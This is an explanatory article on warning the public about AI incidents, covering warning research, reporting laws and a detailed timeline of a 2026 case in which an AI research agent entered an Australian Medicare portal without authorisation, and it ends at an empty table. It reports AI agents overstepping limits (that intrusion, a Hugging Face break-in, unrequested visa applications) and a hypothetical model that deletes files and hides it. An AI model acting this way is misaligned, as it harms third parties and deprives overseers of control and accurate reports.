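# Public warnings about AI incidents: how to reach the people affected

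## What a public warning is, and how it differs from a report

A public warning is a message that tells people at risk what threatens them and what to do about it, sent while acting can still help. Tornado sirens, flood alerts and evacuation orders are familiar examples. AI incidents can now put people at risk too, as when a model breaks into a computer, an intruder takes over an assistant that thousands of people have connected to their email, or fraudsters clone the voices of their victims' relatives. Notice of these incidents usually goes to developers, regulators and security staff. Whether and how to also warn the people who may be harmed is a newer question, and most of the relevant research concerns other hazards.

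A report of an AI incident goes to people who can fix the affected system, while a public warning tells the people at risk what has happened and what they can do about it. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, emailed a report to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's Medicare health scheme. One of OpenAI's models had found a way to make a government server run its instructions, and the email named the statistics page involved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and TechCrunch, dates the intrusion to 18 June, 84 days before the email. A server engineer could act on the email, but a Medicare patient would have found little in it to act on. A warning to the users of a hijacked assistant, by contrast, might read: "An intruder controls the assistant you connected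 to your email. Disconnect it now, in the settings menu, and ignore any payment request it sends."

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Writers on AI incidents often start from the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. For the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. They count injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The net is wide: psychological harm falls under health, an organisation's financial loss under property, and deliberate misuse is still use. An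 AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Near misses, events that could have ended in an incident and did not, belong among the hazards. (Disaster researchers use "hazard" differently, for the flood or the toxic cloud itself.)

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public repository, also record "near harm" as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the border between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's unsettled questions. The Medicare intrusion is close to that border. According to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*, the agent opened public and non-public files in a portal of non-sensitive statistics, such as spending data, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, knew of no evidence that it had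 reached personal information. On those facts, patients had at most a near miss. Whether the government suffered an incident depends on whether unauthorised entry is itself a harm.

The distinction between an incident and a hazard matters a good deal for compiling statistics but less for deciding whether to warn, because a warning has to go out while the event is still only a hazard for at least some of the recipients.

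Dangerous model behaviour, in which a system does something harmful or forbidden that nobody asked of it, is one kind of event that might call for a public warning. The Medicare intrusion is an example. In such cases the affected public, meaning the people an event may harm whether or not they use the AI system, may have no dealings with the developer. If instead an AI system is compromised, such as when an intruder takes over an assistant with access to its users' email and bank accounts, the people at risk are mostly account holders, and the provider has a list of them. With emerging misuse, nobody has a list of the people at risk. Fraud by voice cloning, for example, can affect people who have never used AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating how many people face such fraud by combining census data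 on age with surveys of exposure to scams, but this would not identify them individually.

### Five kinds of notice

People tend to use "notice" or "disclosure" for several kinds of message that organisations put out about AI incidents. These differ in who receives the message and when, what the organisation asks the recipients to do, and whether the message names a specific event.

| Kind of notice | Who receives it | When | What it asks of them | Specific event? |
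|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A regulator, agency or database | Usually after the event | To record, investigate or learn | Yes |
| Disclosure | Anyone who reads it | When the publisher chooses | Nothing in particular | Yes |
| Individual notification | People or organisations the sender has identified as affected | Once the sender has identified them | Often, to limit their own losses | Yes |
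| Public warning | People at risk, whether or not the sender can name them | While acting can still help | A protective action | Yes |
| Standing advice | The general public | At any time | A lasting habit | No |

The kinds overlap, since an individual notification works as a warning to its recipient if it arrives in time and includes instructions on what to do. OpenAI's email notified the agency that ran the server but did nothing for patients. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that when Albanese announced the intrusion about two weeks later, he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". His announcement was a disclosure with some reassurance. For voice cloning, "agree on a family password" is standing advice, while "callers are imitating this bank's fraud department this week; hang up and ring the number on your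 card" is a warning.

The OECD's template for incident reports shows how a report differs from a warning. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The AI system's name, the date and the country are optional, so a submitter could complete every mandatory field and still leave out the facts readers need to recognise that the incident affects them. There is a field for actions already taken but none for what affected people should do, and Perset and colleagues state that they offer no guidance on preventive or corrective action. The template still suits policymakers, who want to compare incidents across countries and spot risky systems.

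A report can in principle lead to a public warning, but someone has to decide to issue one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the actions that follow a report as one of seven things the designers of a reporting system must settle, and a warning could be such an action. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act does not oblige authorities to publish the serious-incident reports they receive, and that the Californian and New York laws require no public disclosure either. Public databases mostly come too late to serve as warnings. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds incidents by scanning the news, in order to inform policy debate, so an entry appears only after journalists have covered the incident.

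### The warning chain

The standard account of how a warning works comes from research on natural and industrial disasters. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and divided a warning system into detection, management and response. The people responsible for detection monitor the danger, judge whether it threatens people and inform the managers. Managers interpret this information, decide whether to warn, choose the wording and channels, and ideally watch how people react so they can correct the message. The public may or may not respond to the warning.

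Each handover can fail. Detectors have withheld bad news because they feared being wrong or did not know whom to call. Mileti and Sorensen found that the decision to warn was among the least understood parts of the system. Mileti and Peek (2000) point out in *The social psychology of public response to warnings* that staff at a nuclear power plant detect the fault, but state, city or county officials usually decide whether to warn, so the plant has no direct link to the people living around it. AI developers already detect some incidents. OpenAI's staff found the June intrusion themselves, in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It is much less clear who would decide whether to warn the public.

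After a message goes out, people still have to receive it, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them, and act. Most try to confirm it by ringing a relative, turning on the news or looking to see whether the neighbours are packing. Mileti and Sorensen say this checking happens alongside every other step and is more a help than a hindrance, because it strengthens understanding and belief. People can drop out at any step, for example by understanding the message but not believing it, or by believing it but assuming it concerns somebody else.

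Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe in more detail how recipients respond to a warning. People get information from warnings, from what they can see or hear of the danger, and from what others around them are doing. If they notice and understand this information, it shapes their perceptions of the threat, of the available protective actions, and of the "stakeholders", meaning the authorities, companies, media and neighbours involved. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need protection, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they must act now. When they lack an answer they look for one, which takes time and can delay them until it is too late to act. Even after they firmly decide to act, a practical obstacle, such as having no car, can stop them. Lindell and Perry add that few people follow every step in order, and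 that a very credible or powerful source can sometimes get people to comply straight away.

Lindell and Perry think people's perceptions of the protective action and of stakeholders sometimes matter more than their perception of the threat. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* gives some support for this. It reports a telephone survey of a town with a petrochemical industry, covering 400 residents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective action and of stakeholders' norms predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors during a chemical release, but how threatening they found the release did not. The survey covered only one community and measured intentions, not behaviour, but it suggests that telling people how to disconnect a hijacked assistant may be more effective than vividly describing what it could do.

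The sequence of steps in responding to a warning probably carries over to AI, but the rates at which people pass each step may not. Mileti and Peek hold that the principles of warning response stay constant across floods, earthquakes, explosions and toxic chemicals, but all of these are physical dangers to people in a particular place. Mileti and Sorensen confined their review to emergencies that threaten whole communities and set aside research on product labels and workplace alarms, which some AI warnings will resemble more closely. Lindell and Perry mention dangers, such as radiation, that people can't see or smell. A compromised AI assistant is similar because it may keep answering normally. Users also can't see whether other people are revoking its access, so they have to rely almost entirely on the warning message. With voice cloning, ringing the supposed relative back on a known number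 both confirms the warning and is the protective action.

Because the steps come one after another, modest losses compound. Let each *p* be the share of people who pass a step among those who passed the step before:

share who act = *p*(receive) × *p*(understand) × *p*(believe) × *p*(judge it personal) × *p*(confirm) × *p*(act)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 people are at risk and 80% pass each step. Then 8,000 receive the warning, 6,400 understand it, 5,120 believe it, 4,096 think it applies to them, 3,277 confirm it to their satisfaction and 2,621 act. No single step looks like a failure, but about three-quarters of the people at risk remain unprotected. Raising only the belief rate, from 80% to 95%, increases the number who act to 3,113. If only 30% receive the warning, 983 act, and at most 3,000 would act even if everyone passed every later step.

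The product can be too pessimistic. Someone who ignores the first message may heed the third, and Mileti and Sorensen mention an older woman who evacuates only because her daughter insists. Word of mouth can also bypass a blocked step. In the past emergencies they tabulated, a median of 38% of those warned heard first from an informal source. The product is still useful for finding the weakest step, which is the place to look.

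### Hits, false alarms, misses and silence

Whoever decides to warn does so before knowing how things will turn out. Afterwards there are four possible verdicts.

| | Harmful event follows | No harmful event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning issued in time** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning in time** | Missed event | Correct silence |

Two measures of false alarms are easy to confuse. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. The false alarm *rate* is the share of harmless events that drew a warning anyway. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious events in a year, 20 of which end in harm, and an agency warns about 60 events and is right about 15. The other 45 warnings are false alarms, so the ratio is 45 out of 60, or 75%. The rate is 45 out of the 980 harmless events, or about 4.6%. The same record can look very bad or very good depending on the measure.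 The public judges by the ratio, because people see the warnings but not the occasions when the agency correctly stayed silent. The evidence on whether false alarms make people stop listening is complicated. For AI, the rate is also hard to compute, because nobody has agreed on what counts as an occasion for a warning.

Two further complications matter more for AI than for weather. The first is that a successful warning can be recorded as a false alarm. A tornado arrives whether or not people take shelter, so a forecaster can check whether the warning was right. But if users disconnect a hijacked assistant in time, the theft never happens. A fair score would therefore depend on whether the threat was real, and not only on whether harm followed. The second complication is luck. As far as anyone knows, the Medicare intrusion hurt no patient, so the 84 days of silence count as correct silence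 from the patients' point of view. Yet for roughly the first two months nobody at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, so that classification reflects the outcome and not anyone's judgement.

### A hard case: the unsafe tendency found in testing

Suppose a developer's testers find that a model with access to a user's files sometimes deletes them and hides the deletions. Nobody has lost anything yet. Is there something to warn about?

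By the OECD's definitions this is a hazard rather than an incident, since Perset and Aranda allow for hazards at any stage of a system's life, including design and training. It may not even be a near miss if the test ran on dummy files in a sealed environment and could not have hurt anyone. The law may not require a report either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's law covers a model's deception of its own developer only when it happens outside evaluations designed to elicit it.

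Whether a message about a model's dangerous behaviour is a public warning depends on whether anyone is exposed to it. If the model is unreleased, there is no affected public and no protective action to recommend, so a public message would be a disclosure, perhaps a valuable one. If the model is already running on people's computers, its users are at risk now and can protect themselves by backing up their files or withdrawing the model's access. That calls for a warning, even though no harmful event has taken place. The requirement that a warning name a specific event should therefore be loosened to allow a specific threat, provided the message identifies the model, the version and the behaviour.

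Earthquake science has also lacked a clear distinction between warnings and general information about risk for decades. Mileti and Sorensen observed that the American scale of earthquake predictions covered both, since a long-term prediction might prompt people to buy insurance and a short-term one might prompt them to leave town. Lindell and Perry describe how people told there is a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years put off preparing because they have no deadline. People told only that a model "may sometimes delete files" would probably delay too. A request to back up before the next session at least tells them when to act.

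This assumes that testing stays inside the laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the system that entered the Medicare portal was a research model, and it reached a real government server. A developer who finds an unsafe tendency during testing has to check what the model could reach during the test before concluding that there is nobody to warn.

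## Who has to be told about an AI incident

Most laws on AI incidents require developers to report them to a public authority. The few laws that require anyone to tell the people at risk are data protection and computer security laws, so they cover an AI incident only when it is also a data breach or a cyberattack. How much this gap matters depends on who is at risk.

### The affected public

The people affected by an AI incident fall into four groups: the system's users, people whose data or computers the system touches, people whom others target with AI, and society at large.

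One incident can involve all four. Suppose again that an intruder has taken over an assistant with access to its users' email. The users are at risk because the intruder can read their mail and write in their name. Everyone who has written to them is also at risk, since their messages and addresses are in the same mailboxes. If the intruder makes the assistant send false invoices to the users' customers, those customers become targets, even if they have never used an AI product. And if the intruder floods a public consultation with made-up opinions from thousands of stolen accounts, society suffers a harm that no individual could take to court.

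The provider has a list of its users and may be able to work out from its logs whose letters the intruder opened, but it has no list of the people the intruder will target next. Incidents that affect society at large pose a different problem, because there is often nothing an individual can do. Citizens can hardly protect themselves against a rigged consultation, so telling journalists and legislators about it may do more good than a warning.

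*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) uses a broader term, "AI subject", for any person, group, organisation or other entity affected by the use of an AI system. It cites earlier research finding that the people harmed are often third parties rather than users. A rule requiring providers to notify only their own customers would therefore miss many of the people who need a warning.

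### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both duties are triggered by a "serious incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses, so a report comes too late to protect the first people harmed, though it could still lead to a warning for others.

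Under Article 73, providers report to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. In its draft guidelines on these reports, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The duty is broad under the draft. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, an indirect causal link is enough, so a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis even if it harmed the patient only after a clinician acted on it. The public consultation on the draft ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), which also lists early warning among the purposes of the duty, though this warning goes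 to authorities.

Article 73 will have little to apply to for some time, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval of the amendments in June 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties apply, an authority that receives a report will have seven days to take appropriate measures under EU product law. Those measures can include a recall, which may alert the public, but Article 73 does not require the provider to tell the people at risk.

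Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. It requires providers to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

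Lawyers disagree about which incidents Article 55 covers. Their dispute is only about what companies must report to the regulator, the AI Office. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company reported the incident to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that it had to, because nobody died or was injured and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews described as the first test of the rules' enforcement in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over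 lab incidents* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three count only if harm has already happened: someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or tampers with them, and people die or are injured as a result; a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm; or the developer loses control of a model, and people die or are injured as a result. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. If someone hijacked an AI assistant and used it to empty a few thousand bank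 accounts, the developer would probably not have to report it under this law.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, and has more experience of public warnings than most recipients of AI reports. The statute lets members of the public send reports to the office, but does not require the office to warn them about incidents.

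New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both shorten the reporting window to 72 hours and use essentially California's definition, which they judge none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met. New York's legislators had earlier considered a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure, and the Illinois law seems not to either, since Fischer and Presta mention no such requirement.

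Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that California requires AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to tell the public how they assess the risk that their technology escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Residents can learn from these disclosures how seriously a company takes such risks, but not that an incident is happening.

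### The White House demand and the federal practices

No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. To fill part of this gap, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies in October 2026 to report any incident with their models immediately and promptly repair any damage it caused. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this directive, the task force's first action, to an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications on a real State Department website.

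Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force then adopted its charter and, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to flag breaches and hacks to federal officials. Remedying harm might well involve telling the victims, but in the process Michael is designing, companies report to the government. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the task force also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That may produce more reports, and more candid ones, but it gives companies no particular reason to tell anyone else.

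A day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their central term, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is a "super intelligence control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit its task or keep humans in charge. A "control near-miss" falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, an analysis of root causes and stronger controls before the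 system runs again, and they set up channels for sharing what happened with the agencies.

This definition covers events that the AI Act and SB 53 do not, because it does not require harm and includes near misses. But an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, so an official cannot tell from the definition alone whether there is anybody to warn. The definition also excludes cases in which an adversary directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The hijacked email assistant would therefore be a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, and fraud by voice cloning would be neither.

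Two bills before Congress would add more duties. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The other would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Neither bill, as Merken and Scarcella describe it, would require companies to tell the people at risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also argues for better information-sharing requirements after the Hugging Face incident.

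### Duties that reach people

Older laws do require organisations to contact individuals. The most familiar is Article 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When a breach of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, the organisation responsible for the data must tell those people without undue delay and in plain language. It must describe the breach, the likely consequences and its response, and give a contact. It does not have to tell them if the data were unreadable, for instance because of encryption, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement instead.

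That last provision comes close to a public warning. Oddly, the article requires the organisation to describe its own countermeasures but not to tell recipients what they should do. Advice for recipients appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding in the same way.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is better in this respect but covers fewer organisations. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. Under Article 23, they must send the national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Where appropriate, they must also notify the users of their services. Where applicable, they must tell users who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what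 they can do about it, which can happen before any harm occurs. The authority may also inform the public itself, or order the organisation to do so, when public awareness is needed to prevent or deal with an incident. Of the duties compared here, this is the closest to a public warning as civil-defence researchers understand it, but the words "where appropriate" and "where applicable" leave the organisation considerable discretion.

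Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Duty to tell people at risk? |
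|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if life is in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
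| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | None reported |
| White House demand | AI developers | Federal officials | Immediately | None stated |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers who choose to follow them | The three agencies | Voluntary | No |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Investors | Four business days | No |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Organisations responsible for personal data | The people concerned | Without undue delay | Yes, if the risk is high |
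| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors | National authority, and sometimes users | 24 hours for the early warning | Sometimes |
| US state breach laws | Companies holding personal information | The people concerned | Varies by state | Yes, for certain data |

The two European duties help most when an AI system has been compromised. An intruder who reads thousands of mailboxes through an assistant has clearly caused a breach of personal data, and the risk to the owners is high. Article 34 also protects people who are not the provider's customers but wrote to the owners, since their data are in the mailboxes too. NIS2 would also apply if the provider is in a listed sector. AI development is not listed, but a company that sells its model as a cloud service may count as a cloud provider.

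Whether anyone has to be told about dangerous model behaviour depends on what the model did. If an agent deletes a clinic's patient records, the loss may count as a data breach, and the clinic may have to tell its patients. If testers discover the agent's tendency to delete files before any are lost, there is no breach and Article 34 does not apply. Merken and Scarcella find the same gap in American law, where a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computer, the duty to tell people falls on the organisation whose data the agent reached, and that organisation may not know about the intrusion. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's own staff found it.

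Neither law covers most emerging misuse. A fraudster who clones a voice from a public video has not breached any organisation's security, so nobody has a duty under Article 34 to warn the victim's relatives about fraudulent calls. The NIS2 provision on cyber threats is hard to apply to a telephone company whose customers receive such calls, because the directive defines a significant threat by its technical characteristics, and a convincing phone call doesn't clearly fit that definition. The targets of somebody else's AI and society at large therefore have almost no legal claim to a warning.

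### What companies tell investors

Companies might warn people even where no law requires it, and public filings are one way to check what they admit. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they face liability for misstatements. Allmendinger and colleagues asked how often such filings had mentioned the kind of harm an AI system later caused.

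The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event.

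In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. In 845 it had disclosed the risk both before and after, in 99 only afterwards and in seven only before. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

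The coverage also depended on who was harmed. Companies had left out the type of risk for 41% of incidents harming individuals or organisations and for 78% of those harming society. The figure was 42% for fraud, scams and manipulation, even though one might expect investors to care about fraud. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that in most of these cases a user or a third party misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, so the victims bore the loss and the platform rarely paid. A few careless firms do not fully explain the gap between system failures and social harms, which was still 52 percentage points among the 13 companies involved in both. The overall undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but disclosure has hardly improved for social system harms, 96% of which have gone undisclosed since 2024.

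A match means only that a filing mentioned the general type of risk. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors about that type of risk, so the incident counts as covered, but an annual report is very unlikely to have warned the student. In the other cases, companies may have emailed their customers or put a notice in the app. The study did not look at such messages, so we can't conclude from the 1.7% that these companies kept quiet. The study also leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

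Filings can show that a company had recognised a type of harm by a certain date, which would be useful evidence if it later claimed that it couldn't have warned anyone. In their filings, companies seem to write about harms that may cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that public authorities should make harms to others expensive, for instance through fines. That would probably lead companies to tell investors more, but it is less clear that they would tell victims, because a warning to victims can also invite lawsuits.

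### Arrangements in other countries

Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU and the American states with a mandatory reporting scheme specific to AI as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* does count China, where a regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. There too, the required reports go to companies and the state rather than to the people affected. Authorities elsewhere often lack even the information they would need to write a warning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not.

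The broadest comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public documents up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for monitoring AI risks, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

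The report gives no separate figure for notifying the public. Its reporting indicator includes a yes-or-no question on whether a country has formal arrangements for sharing incident information among institutions *or* notifying the public, so a government that only passes reports between ministries gets the same "yes" as one that tells its citizens. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* treats sharing and public disclosure separately, which seems wiser. To reach the second-highest tier, which already counts as relatively stable, a country needs a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and some record of having handled an incident. Only the top tier also requires the arrangement for sharing or notifying. Some of the countries in that best-prepared quarter may therefore have no formal way of telling the public about an AI incident.

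## How notice travelled in the incidents of 2026

Few laws required the companies whose models caused incidents in 2026 to notify anyone, so they mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is the best documented case. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on these papers and can be used to work out where the news was delayed and for how long.

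### The Medicare intrusion, step by step

The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It had just tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, it was still late morning on 18 June, which is presumably why Albanese and many news reports give the earlier date. The often-quoted figure of 84 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's email counts from the Californian date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days.

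OpenAI's security team had a written record of the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had got in "without a private account or password", read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". It offered to brief the agency and send supporting evidence.

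Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until 2.12 pm on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived, when the cybersecurity team found it in a daily sweep of the inbox. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and its head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives in the agency "an initial heads-up". Analysts worked on the vulnerability overnight while colleagues were already strengthening the server's defences. On Tuesday, with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission), the team confirmed the vulnerability. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service, the same day.

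The news took longer to leave the technical side of government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion on about 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, government staffers worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. Bot Mutiny adds that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing twelve days earlier. Albanese had made the intrusion public by 7.14 am on 24 September, Canberra time, when SBS News reported it.

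### Apology, criticism and a correction

OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia*, dated 28 September 2026, the company apologised for the intrusions and its handling of them, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

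Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026). He also objected that notice went only to a generic inbox. That choice looks stranger still because Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the intrusion.

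On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon promised that OpenAI would immediately notify the relevant parties of any future breach and keep them updated, and said it would support laws making such reports mandatory.

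OpenAI spent weeks preparing a full account, but the one it sent was still inaccurate. Its email of 10 September said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system. By the end of the month it was saying that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). An administrator who relied on the email would have had less reason to replace those credentials. The finding that mattered most to patients has not changed so far. OpenAI's review has found no evidence that the agent reached medical records, either through the Medicare portal or at the three other Australian agencies whose websites its agents visited.

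An earlier announcement would not have helped patients protect themselves, because a portal of aggregate statistics has no patient accounts to lock or passwords to change. Australians instead used the news as citizens, and twelve days after the announcement their members of parliament were questioning Kwon.

### Where the 97 days went

From the intrusion to the announcement, 97 days passed. It is worth splitting them into separate delays, because different people can shorten each one.

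| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
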